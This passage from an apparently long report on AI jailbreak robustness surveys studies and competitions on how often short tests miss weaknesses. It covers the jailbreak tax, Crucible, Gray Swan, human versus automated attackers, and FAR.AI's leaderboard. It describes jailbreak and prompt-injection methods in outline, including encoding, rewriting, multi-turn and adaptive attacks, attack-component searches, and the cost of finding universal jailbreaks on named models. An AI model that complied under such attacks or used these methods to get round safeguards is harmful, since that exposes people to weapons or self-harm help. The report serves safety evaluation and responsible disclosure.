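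Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, while the loss of accuracy across attacks reached 26%. That loss was measured against accuracy on problems reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions, so that strange wording wouldn't count against the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They also found that larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

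Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about stronger models. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

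The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with the jailbreaks they used. Zhu and colleagues used 28, of which 19 put the request into a code. More capable models are better at decoding, and the researchers found that Opus 4.5 could decode some messages that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. In the earlier study, the attacks that reduced performance most had another model rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting confuses the problem, even a more capable model may be unable to recover the information it needs.

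Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to put in front of a request so that classifiers let it through. With this attack, Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy at maximum effort. On the three models with these classifiers, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past them. Most of the other jailbreaks were nearly always blocked, so they would be little use to an attacker even though they reduced strong models' accuracy only slightly.

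Some loss remained on harder work. Across all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test, a subset of jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out a longer task. The main results cover only one company's models and only multiple-choice questions, which are easier to grade than a plan for a weapon but not much like one. Still, the advice from Anthropic's researchers not to rely on the jailbreak tax carries some weight, because the company would benefit if jailbroken models were useless.

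The jailbreak tax gives little reason to dismiss the Grok 4 answers. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy more when they add more text, and the forum user added very little. In xAI's tests without safeguards, Grok 4 scored 47% on finding mistakes in biology lab protocols, compared with 38% for human experts. These results don't show that any particular answer in the post was correct, but they make it unsafe to assume the answers were nonsense.

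Readers of the post also disagreed about how much the answers mattered. One argued that existential risk depends on how capable a model is, and that refusing to produce ugly text does almost nothing to reduce it. The user mostly agreed, and thought the most immediate danger was to vulnerable people who could easily get instructions for self-harm. A crude answer could be as dangerous to them as an expert one.

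### Comparing one model with another

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing jailbreak success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). The same conditions apply when someone gets help from one chatbot and a refusal from another, and naturally concludes that the first is less safe.

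Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, one with a success rate of 89% and the other with 31%. The first attack was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 answers passed, while the second had one final answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. They liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

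Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request initially beat the fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. After they limited both to five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%.

A comparison can also fail the second condition when the test requests aren't really prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would therefore seem less compliant than it was.

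Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors. This happens if it recognizes 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second.

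The Grok 4 post contrasts xAI with other developers but doesn't report results for the same seven requests on their models. A fair informal comparison would send each model the same requests the same number of times, in new conversations, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With only a few attempts, the results would still be uncertain.

### What to record and report

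The wording, number of attempts and model version matter for a single success as much as for a repeated test. Someone reporting a jailbreak should also keep:

- every refusal that came before the success, including those on other subjects
- the result of sending the same request without the added technique, the same number of times
- the result of a few repeats in new conversations, if they can be done safely
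- the full answer, with a note on who judged it and what they know about the subject
- the date, the app or service, and the type of account, since safeguards can differ between them.

Testing the same request without the jailbreak technique shows whether the technique had any effect. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this comparison because a model might have answered the plain request anyway if asked often enough.

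The exact prompt and answer should go privately to the developer. A public post can still describe the general subject, the number of attempts and the developer's response. The Grok 4 user withheld the most dangerous answers but printed some of the requests, which made the report easier to check and to misuse. Zhu and colleagues left out their full jailbreak templates to avoid misuse. Fifteen of their 28 jailbreaks came from outside testers through Anthropic's bug bounty program, so private reports can end up in published research.

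A user can report a jailbreak without first collecting dozens of dangerous answers. Schwinn and colleagues found that sending harmful queries to commercial models often led to account suspensions. Users should not try to verify instructions by following them. The developer can have specialists check the content and can run the prompt many more times. If the developer later announces a fix, it should also test reworded versions of the prompt, because blocking the original may leave the weakness in place.

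## Manual and automated attempts on targets known to be breakable

To measure how often a short test misses a weakness, researchers need many people to attack targets that definitely have one. The security company Dreadnode comes close to providing this with Crucible, a free website where people practice attacking AI systems. In each challenge, a successful attacker gets a secret string of characters, called a flag. The site checks the flag automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

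*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 30 Crucible challenges that involve language models. During a 400-day period from February 2024 to March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on them. At least seven users solved each challenge, so every user who failed one had missed a weakness that others found.

### How often people failed

The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. But when Mulla and colleagues counted all of a user's attempts at a challenge as one case, 48.8% of cases ended in a solution.

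The success rate per attempt is low partly because a few people made very many attempts. One user made 37,698. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and 0.03% of them succeeded. The rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to one person's chances of success.

Users who failed a challenge spent a median of 42 minutes on it, compared with 22 minutes for those who succeeded, so impatience doesn't explain all the failures either.

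Users who worked entirely by hand failed 52.4% of the challenges they tried. Among challenges that at least one of them solved, their failure rate ranged from 5% on the easiest to 96% on the hardest. Every manual user failed on two other challenges, though fewer than 20 people tried each of those by hand.

### What a 52% miss rate does to a belief

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a target is breakable, which means odds of 9 to 1. If a manual tester with the average miss rate then finds nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the miss rate:

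9 × 0.524 = 4.7 to 1,

which is a probability of 82.5%. A person who started at 50% would end at 34%. These are real changes of mind, but the first person should still think that the target is probably breakable.

More testers help less than this calculation suggests, because some challenges are too hard for nearly everyone. The manual miss rate averages 58% across the 30 challenges, with each challenge weighted equally. If every challenge had that rate, five people working separately would all fail 7% of the time. With the actual rates, they would all fail about 25% of the time. Five clean results would then lower a 90% belief that a target is breakable to 69% rather than 37%.

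### Did automation make the difference?

Users who relied on software for at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for manual users. This group includes 160 cases in which a user worked only with software, with a success rate of 76.9%, and 187 in which a user combined software with manual work, with a rate of 63.1%. Together they make up 5.2% of all cases. (The paper's abstract gives this as the share of users, but it is the share of user-challenge pairs.)

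Nobody asked the users how they had worked, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first divided each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They then classified the sessions in stages:

1. Simple rules settled the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. One with ten or fewer counted as manual.
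2. The researchers labeled 159 sessions by hand and trained a classifier on features such as the number of attempts and the regularity of their timing.
3. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the sessions that the classifier had flagged as possibly automated.

This process labeled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that it probably mislabeled some manual sessions, particularly those of people who typed at a steady pace.

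A more serious problem is that the labeling rules depend partly on how many attempts a user made. Someone who gave up after three prompts would normally count as a manual failure, while any session with more than 1,000 attempts would count as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. People who can write an attack script may also know more about language models, so they might have done better by hand too.

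The mixed cases are hard to interpret for another reason. If a user finds a promising approach by hand and then has a script try 500 variations of it, the success counts as automated, even though the person had the idea.

The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap between manual and automated success rates. The automated group had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. At the published rates, manual users facing the same mix of challenges as the automated group would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their overall rate. The gap probably comes from some combination of software, skill and persistence, which these data can't separate. The possibility that persistence contributes is reason enough to be cautious when judging a half-hour session.

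The one apparent advantage of manual work was speed. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual users were about 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, although the medians they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, imply a ratio of nearly eight. One person got a flag with their twelfth message by presenting the request as a guessing game, while an automated session on another challenge succeeded on its 614th attempt. But few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes, so scripts were used on the harder ones.

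Automated attackers can also fail on targets that people can break. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models attack 70 Crucible challenges, usually ten times each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. The models often needed minutes where people had taken hours or days, though the human times probably include breaks. Yet all 12 models failed on extractor2, across more than 100 runs in total, while 99 of the 444 people who tried it (22%) had solved it.

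### Why a chatbot session could miss more

Crucible's challenges mostly used models that were already old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. In many, users had to extract a secret that the model had been instructed to protect. Others involved prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that a model mistakes for instructions it should obey. Neither task is the same as getting past a refusal, and an instruction to keep a secret is probably a weaker barrier than refusal training combined with classifiers.

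Crucible users also had advantages over a person probing a chatbot, who may take a failed attempt as evidence that the model is safe. Crucible users knew a solution existed, so a failure was a reason to try something else. The platform also confirmed every success, while a chatbot user has to judge whether an attempt succeeded. And Crucible users could devote all their attempts to a single goal, while the user in the example spread 27 messages over about twenty requests.

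As in the software defect studies, the miss rate leaves out weaknesses that nobody has found, so it probably understates how much testers miss.

Chatbot users have one advantage, which is that help with any of the many prohibited subjects would reveal a problem. On Crucible, only one result counts as a success. But 52% is still probably an underestimate of the miss rate for a well-guarded model with only a few narrow weaknesses.

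### When people did much better than software

In 2024, skilled people had a large advantage over the standard automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI, tested four jailbreak defenses on the small model Llama 3 8B, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried to get the model to comply with each request, with 30 minutes each, and an attack counted as successful only if both human reviewers and GPT-4o agreed that it had worked.

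| Defense | People | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used different settings. The results for LAT fit the familiar summary of this study, that people exceeded 70% while automated attacks stayed in single digits. The results for DERTA do not, and people fell short of 70% on RR.

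People could also hold a conversation with the model, whereas each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the human successes took more than one message. Li and colleagues warn that the results don't prove people are better attackers, since the costs and conditions differed so much.

Successful attacks in this study took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defense. This is encouraging for informal probing, because half an hour can be enough to break a weak model. However, most of the attackers had already tested at least three leading language models before release, and they still failed on 12% to 48% of the requests.

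The automated results alone would also have misled readers about which of two defenses was stronger against human attackers. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people.

### One person, a crowd and a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) offers a more even comparison. It tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

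They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They had given 29 of the same scenarios to an automated search program, which used a language model to revise earlier attempts based on feedback from the target. All 29 involved indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

For each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded. The search program succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

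The crowd's perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how well any one member did. All 29 scenarios were breakable, but the best of the three people who tried them all missed a quarter of the weaknesses, and the other two missed more than 31%. These three stayed in a competition with cash prizes long enough to try every scenario, which is much more than a casual user would do.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the comparison has problems in both directions. Hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, while the program had a single run, and its results varied a lot between runs. People also divided their effort unevenly, so some individual failures may reflect a lack of interest.

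### Large public competitions

Larger competitions show that a crowd can be far more likely to succeed than a single attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with support from AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents that could use simulated tools such as databases and payment systems. Every model eventually failed on every type of prohibited behavior in the test.

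The part of this competition closest to ordinary refusals was asking directly in chat for prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams. Participants succeeded in 4.8% of these sessions. If that rate applied to one session by an average participant, a failed session would lower someone's confidence that the model can be broken from 90% to 89.5%.

The organizers then selected 4,700 of the strongest successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models failed on nearly all of the behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts. An attacker who starts with proven techniques is much better placed than a casual user who has to invent them.

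Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025, on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, and at least once for each of the 37 behaviors in the main results. Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at least once for 13 behaviors.

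The difference matters for a short test, so the table uses these rates to estimate what twenty independent attempts spread across the scenarios would miss. It also includes the individual and the search program from the previous competition.

| Test with a clean result | Chance of missing the weakness | A 90% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 60% |
| Best individual in Nasr and colleagues' comparison | 25% | 69% |
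| Search program in the same comparison | 31% | 74% |
| Twenty attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 89% |

The same twenty attempts would be a fairly good test of one model and almost useless on the other. The figures for both models are rough because they treat every participant as average. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person made all 63 successful attacks that used the most widely effective template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

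The competition was easier for attackers than most real products are. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off any additional filters. A casual user of a commercial service would probably succeed less often.

Gray Swan has continued to hold these competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026, with new scenarios intended to match what current models can do.

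### An automated attacker that outperforms people

By 2026, people no longer had a clear advantage over automated attackers, at least in prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. During training, it earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

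The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had to replace the human-written attacks with its own. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it couldn't test its attacks first, and did better when it could experiment on the target. GPT-Red did better still, and succeeded in far more scenarios than the human attackers had.

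GPT-Red could experiment using a tool that gave it much more information than a chat window does, including feedback from judges and, in some cases, the probabilities of the target's words. The comparison also covers only prompt injection, although OpenAI trained GPT-Red to get past refusals too. Wallace and colleagues caution that it isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it misses.

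OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers reran the competition's human attacks on this model and, after correcting one grading error, found that none succeeded. On harder held-out tests, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, the model's average resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Someone who tried only the old human attacks would have missed these weaknesses.

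## Four frontier models under plain requests and automated search

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has tested the same models both by asking plainly for prohibited help and by searching for jailbreaks. Comparing the results shows how well a plain test predicts what a search will find. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used 360 prohibited requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13.

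In the plain test, the researchers sent each request ten times with nothing added, to imitate someone who repeats a question until the model answers. A request counted against the model if at least one of the ten answers gave real help, so the result is an attack success rate over ten attempts (ASR@10). For the search, they ran 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

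| Model | Plain requests answered | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical results on plain requests, even though the test collected 3,600 responses from each model, far more than any informal session would. But nearly half of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Gemini, and none were against GPT.

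The plain test did single out Grok. If Grok and Gemini had been equally likely to fail, their failures would split as unevenly as 15 to one in only about one test in 2,000. Failing the plain test was therefore a useful warning, at least among these four models. Passing was much weaker evidence of robustness, because Gemini passed almost perfectly and automated search still broke it easily.

### What a user with twenty requests would see

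Suppose a user picks 20 of the 360 requests at random and sends each one ten times, in new conversations. If K of the 360 requests would get help within ten attempts, the chance that the user's 20 include at least one of them is

1 − C(360 − K, 20)/C(360, 20),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For Grok, K is 15 and the chance is 58%. For Gemini and GPT, K is 1 and the chance is 20/360, or about 6%.

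After 200 messages, 42% of such users would have seen nothing wrong with Grok, compared with 94% for Gemini and 94% for GPT. A clean result therefore gives the user no reason to think a model is more like GPT-5.6 Sol than like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Someone who sent each request only once would see fewer failures. If Grok helped with each of its 15 requests in only one attempt out of ten, a user who asked twenty random questions once each would have about an 8% chance of seeing a failure. The actual chance is probably between 8% and 58%.

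The kind of request mattered even more than the number. Half of the 360 requests were technical questions with no stated bad intention, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful. All 15 of Grok's failures were on technical questions. A user who sent 20 randomly chosen technical questions ten times each would have an 84% chance of seeing a failure. A user who did the same with openly harmful requests would probably see none, because Grok didn't answer any of those 180.

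Most people who probe a chatbot informally ask openly harmful questions, such as how to make a nerve agent. Even a weakly guarded model recognizes these. The technical questions took much more work to write. FAR.AI had a jailbroken model draft them, then paid outside specialists to check that each one made scientific sense and had little legitimate use.

Ambiguity in the technical questions probably doesn't explain most of Grok's 15 failures. The specialists disagreed about some questions, mainly in chemistry and explosives, but seven of the failures were on radiological and nuclear questions, three on cyber and one on biology, where the specialists mostly agreed. Timm and colleagues also asked each model to classify the requests without answering them. Grok labeled 359 of the 360 as harmful or declined to label them, so it had answered at least 14 questions that it didn't label safe.

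### What stopped the plain requests

A filter blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. The score of 0 out of 360 is good evidence about the filter, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without it. The filter doesn't block everything, since Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The other developers' filters were more selective.

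| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0% to 3% | 0% to 3% | 39% |
| Biological | 81% to 100% | 97% to 100% | 81% to 83% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% to 20% | 0% | 3% to 8% |
| Explosives | 6% to 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 81% to 94% | 0% | 0% |

Each range gives the shares of the two kinds of plain request that were blocked before the model could answer. Biology was the only domain in which filters blocked most requests to Gemini and Grok, and the only one in which neither model had a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the filters helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, where its filter blocked almost no plain requests. Its protection there, at least against plain requests, must have come mostly from the model's own refusals.

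The zeros in the search likewise apply to whole systems, including their filters. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks. That figure probably excludes the filters, because OpenAI reports it when describing its work on the model's trained refusals. The search used different attacks, but the filters are still a likely reason that a model with this refusal rate got a zero.

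### Random attacks and an expert's attacks

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three components were basic strategies for presenting a request, such as a fictional setting or a document with a gap to fill. The rest were optional extras, including personas, ways of disguising text, and fixed follow-up messages. The components can form more than 100 million attacks.

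For the random attacks, software used each basic strategy about equally often and chose the extras at random. For the other 500, one experienced attacker chose extras that tend to work, without tailoring them to a particular model. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. Against Grok, the figures were 6.3% and 77%.

A tester would need to try 165 of the random attacks on Gemini to have a 95% chance of including a universal jailbreak, but only five of the expert's attacks. The random attacks did worse partly because they included extras that the expert left out, which either had no effect or made an attack less likely to succeed.

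The two approaches succeeded most on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Gemini and Grok, the correlation between the two approaches' success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new ones. That may be true, but the expert was working with the same components and so had little opportunity to find a new kind of weakness.

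Testing all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 queries per model. To reduce this, the researchers screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests in the domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, was a universal jailbreak.

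The first stage took only 60,000 queries per model. It also discarded few good attacks through bad luck, since an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

The threshold affects the results more. An attack that works on 60% of a domain's requests isn't counted, although it would be very useful to someone who wants a single answer. A model with no universal jailbreaks can therefore still give harmful answers under attack, as Fable 5 did in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*. Timm and colleagues' count of universal jailbreaks shows only that no attack reached the threshold against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though they describe both models as "robust to all jailbreaks tested".

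### How often the judge was wrong

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for content. The list of expected content came from a jailbroken model's answers to the same request.

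Five of FAR.AI's own attackers labeled 600 responses by hand to check the judge. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a recheck of the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to make a judge look better, because it doesn't catch mistakes the judge shared with the first labeler.

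Because the judge misses so many successes, the 75% threshold is much stricter than it sounds. If the errors are spread evenly, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests for its measured rate to average 75%, so an attack that worked on 90% would usually fall short.

The judge made the most errors of this kind in biology, where it missed a third of the real successes. An attack that worked every time would average only 67% and have about an 8% chance of reaching the threshold on 72 requests. Without other evidence, it would be hard to tell whether the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology came from good safeguards or a bad judge.

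Ten of the expert's attacks, however, reached the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3, an older model, while none did against Grok 4.5. The judge's errors therefore can't be spread evenly. It probably identifies the full answers from a strong attack more easily than the partial answers from a weak one. xAI's biology safeguards also seem to have improved between the two versions, although Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

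False successes were less of a problem in the plain test. If the judge had mistaken 2.3% of refusals for help, it would have counted about 80 false successes in 3,600 responses. It counted help on only one request each for GPT and Gemini, so it must make far fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the confusing answers that attacks produce. Either of those two counts could still be the judge's error.

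The 600 responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and older models from the other three developers. After the second look, none of the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success, so the check can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses real successes from Claude or GPT models. This gap matters because the study's most reassuring results are for newer models in those two families.

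### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It divided the money spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, goes further, saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The results don't support this, because the count of 63 includes any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

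An average can also be misleading when many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea. Someone who needs only one jailbreak cares about the cost of the first, which may be higher. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries candidates in random order, tests each on eight requests, and pays for about 100 tests only if a candidate does well. The attacker stops once a candidate passes the longer test. The expected cost is

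price per query × average queries per candidate × candidates per success × R,

where R is a correction for near-duplicates. If every successful attack is different, R is 1, and it rises as they become more alike.

For example, suppose a query costs two cents and one candidate in ten passes the short test. The attacker then uses an average of 17.5 queries per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal and R is 2, the expected cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35.

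| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

By this estimate, chemistry was the easiest domain to break for both models, although neither had answered any of the 72 plain chemistry requests. Someone relying on the plain test would have concluded that Grok was weakest on radiological and nuclear questions and safe on chemistry. The judge made more false positives in chemistry than in other domains, which may slightly exaggerate the difference.

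The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. If the attacker skips the short test and gives every candidate the long one, the costs are roughly five to eleven times as high. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the table gives $206. The models stayed in the same order under all the settings the researchers used, so the costs are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The costs also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

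For Claude and GPT, the researchers could give only a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks is 0.3%. An attacker would therefore need to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one.

Timm and colleagues describe $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend if a jailbreak exists, but it is a bound on the average cost, and in a random search about one attacker in ten succeeds for a tenth of the average. The figure is also the same for all four models wherever the search found nothing, even though their prices per query differ. It hardly changes when the attacker uses the short test, although by the researchers' own formula that test should make it much cheaper to reject a bad candidate. The figure therefore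 reflects the size of the experiment more than the strength of any one model.

### What the zeros leave open

Like twenty refusals in a chat window, the two zeros for Claude and GPT can't rule out that untried attacks would succeed, though they come from a much larger sample. If 0.3% of the 100 million possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, there would be 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 attacks make such a miss less likely, because they were much more effective against the other models.

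Neither set of attacks used the model's responses to decide what to try next. The software sent a fixed message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but acknowledged that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with adaptive conversations on 15 proprietary models. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% for conversations, and Cisco concluded that single-message results do not reliably predict conversation results. The experts in the next section could also adapt their attacks, over many hours.

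The models' reasoning settings differed too. Gemini and Grok ran at their highest level throughout, while Claude and GPT ran at a medium level in the first stage. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage and can't explain why they did better.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting information that is both harmful and accurate. FAR.AI tested for consistency but not accuracy, so some of the 385 jailbreaks against Grok might produce detailed instructions that wouldn't work. The researchers doubt that this matters much, and cite work by Zhu and colleagues on the jailbreak tax.

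All the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, where developers have put the most effort into safeguards. A model that fails there probably has weaknesses elsewhere, but refusing these requests doesn't show that it is robust in other areas. For example, a filter that blocks every question about explosives may not block a request for help forging a prescription.

### Newer models

The July results can't be assumed to hold for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 series and Grok 4.8, because safeguards can change a lot between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the same set. OpenAI also reports, based on its own and outside tests, that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks in long interactions.

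Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides independent figures for some models from November. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks with one or more messages.

| Model and date of report | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

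OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but none scored zero. If attempts were independent, twenty attempts at getting help with chemical weapons would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are derived from single-attempt rates with practiced attacks, so they can't show whether either model has become safer since FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks in July.

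Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a newer index that scores 56 models on four public tests and one created for the index, which checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. To correct for excessive refusal, models lose points for refusing harmless requests on the same subjects. FAR.AI's plain test had no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked every message about chemistry would have received a perfect score in that domain.

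In Gray Swan's public competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, apparently for this competition, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. The other 74% broke none, even though other people broke the same set of models more than 157,000 times.

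## Safeguards that took experts hours to break

FAR.AI and Gray Swan measured robustness in attempts, people and dollars. The UK institute AISI measures the hours a specialist needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its figures suggest how far even a specialist would get in half an hour of probing.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

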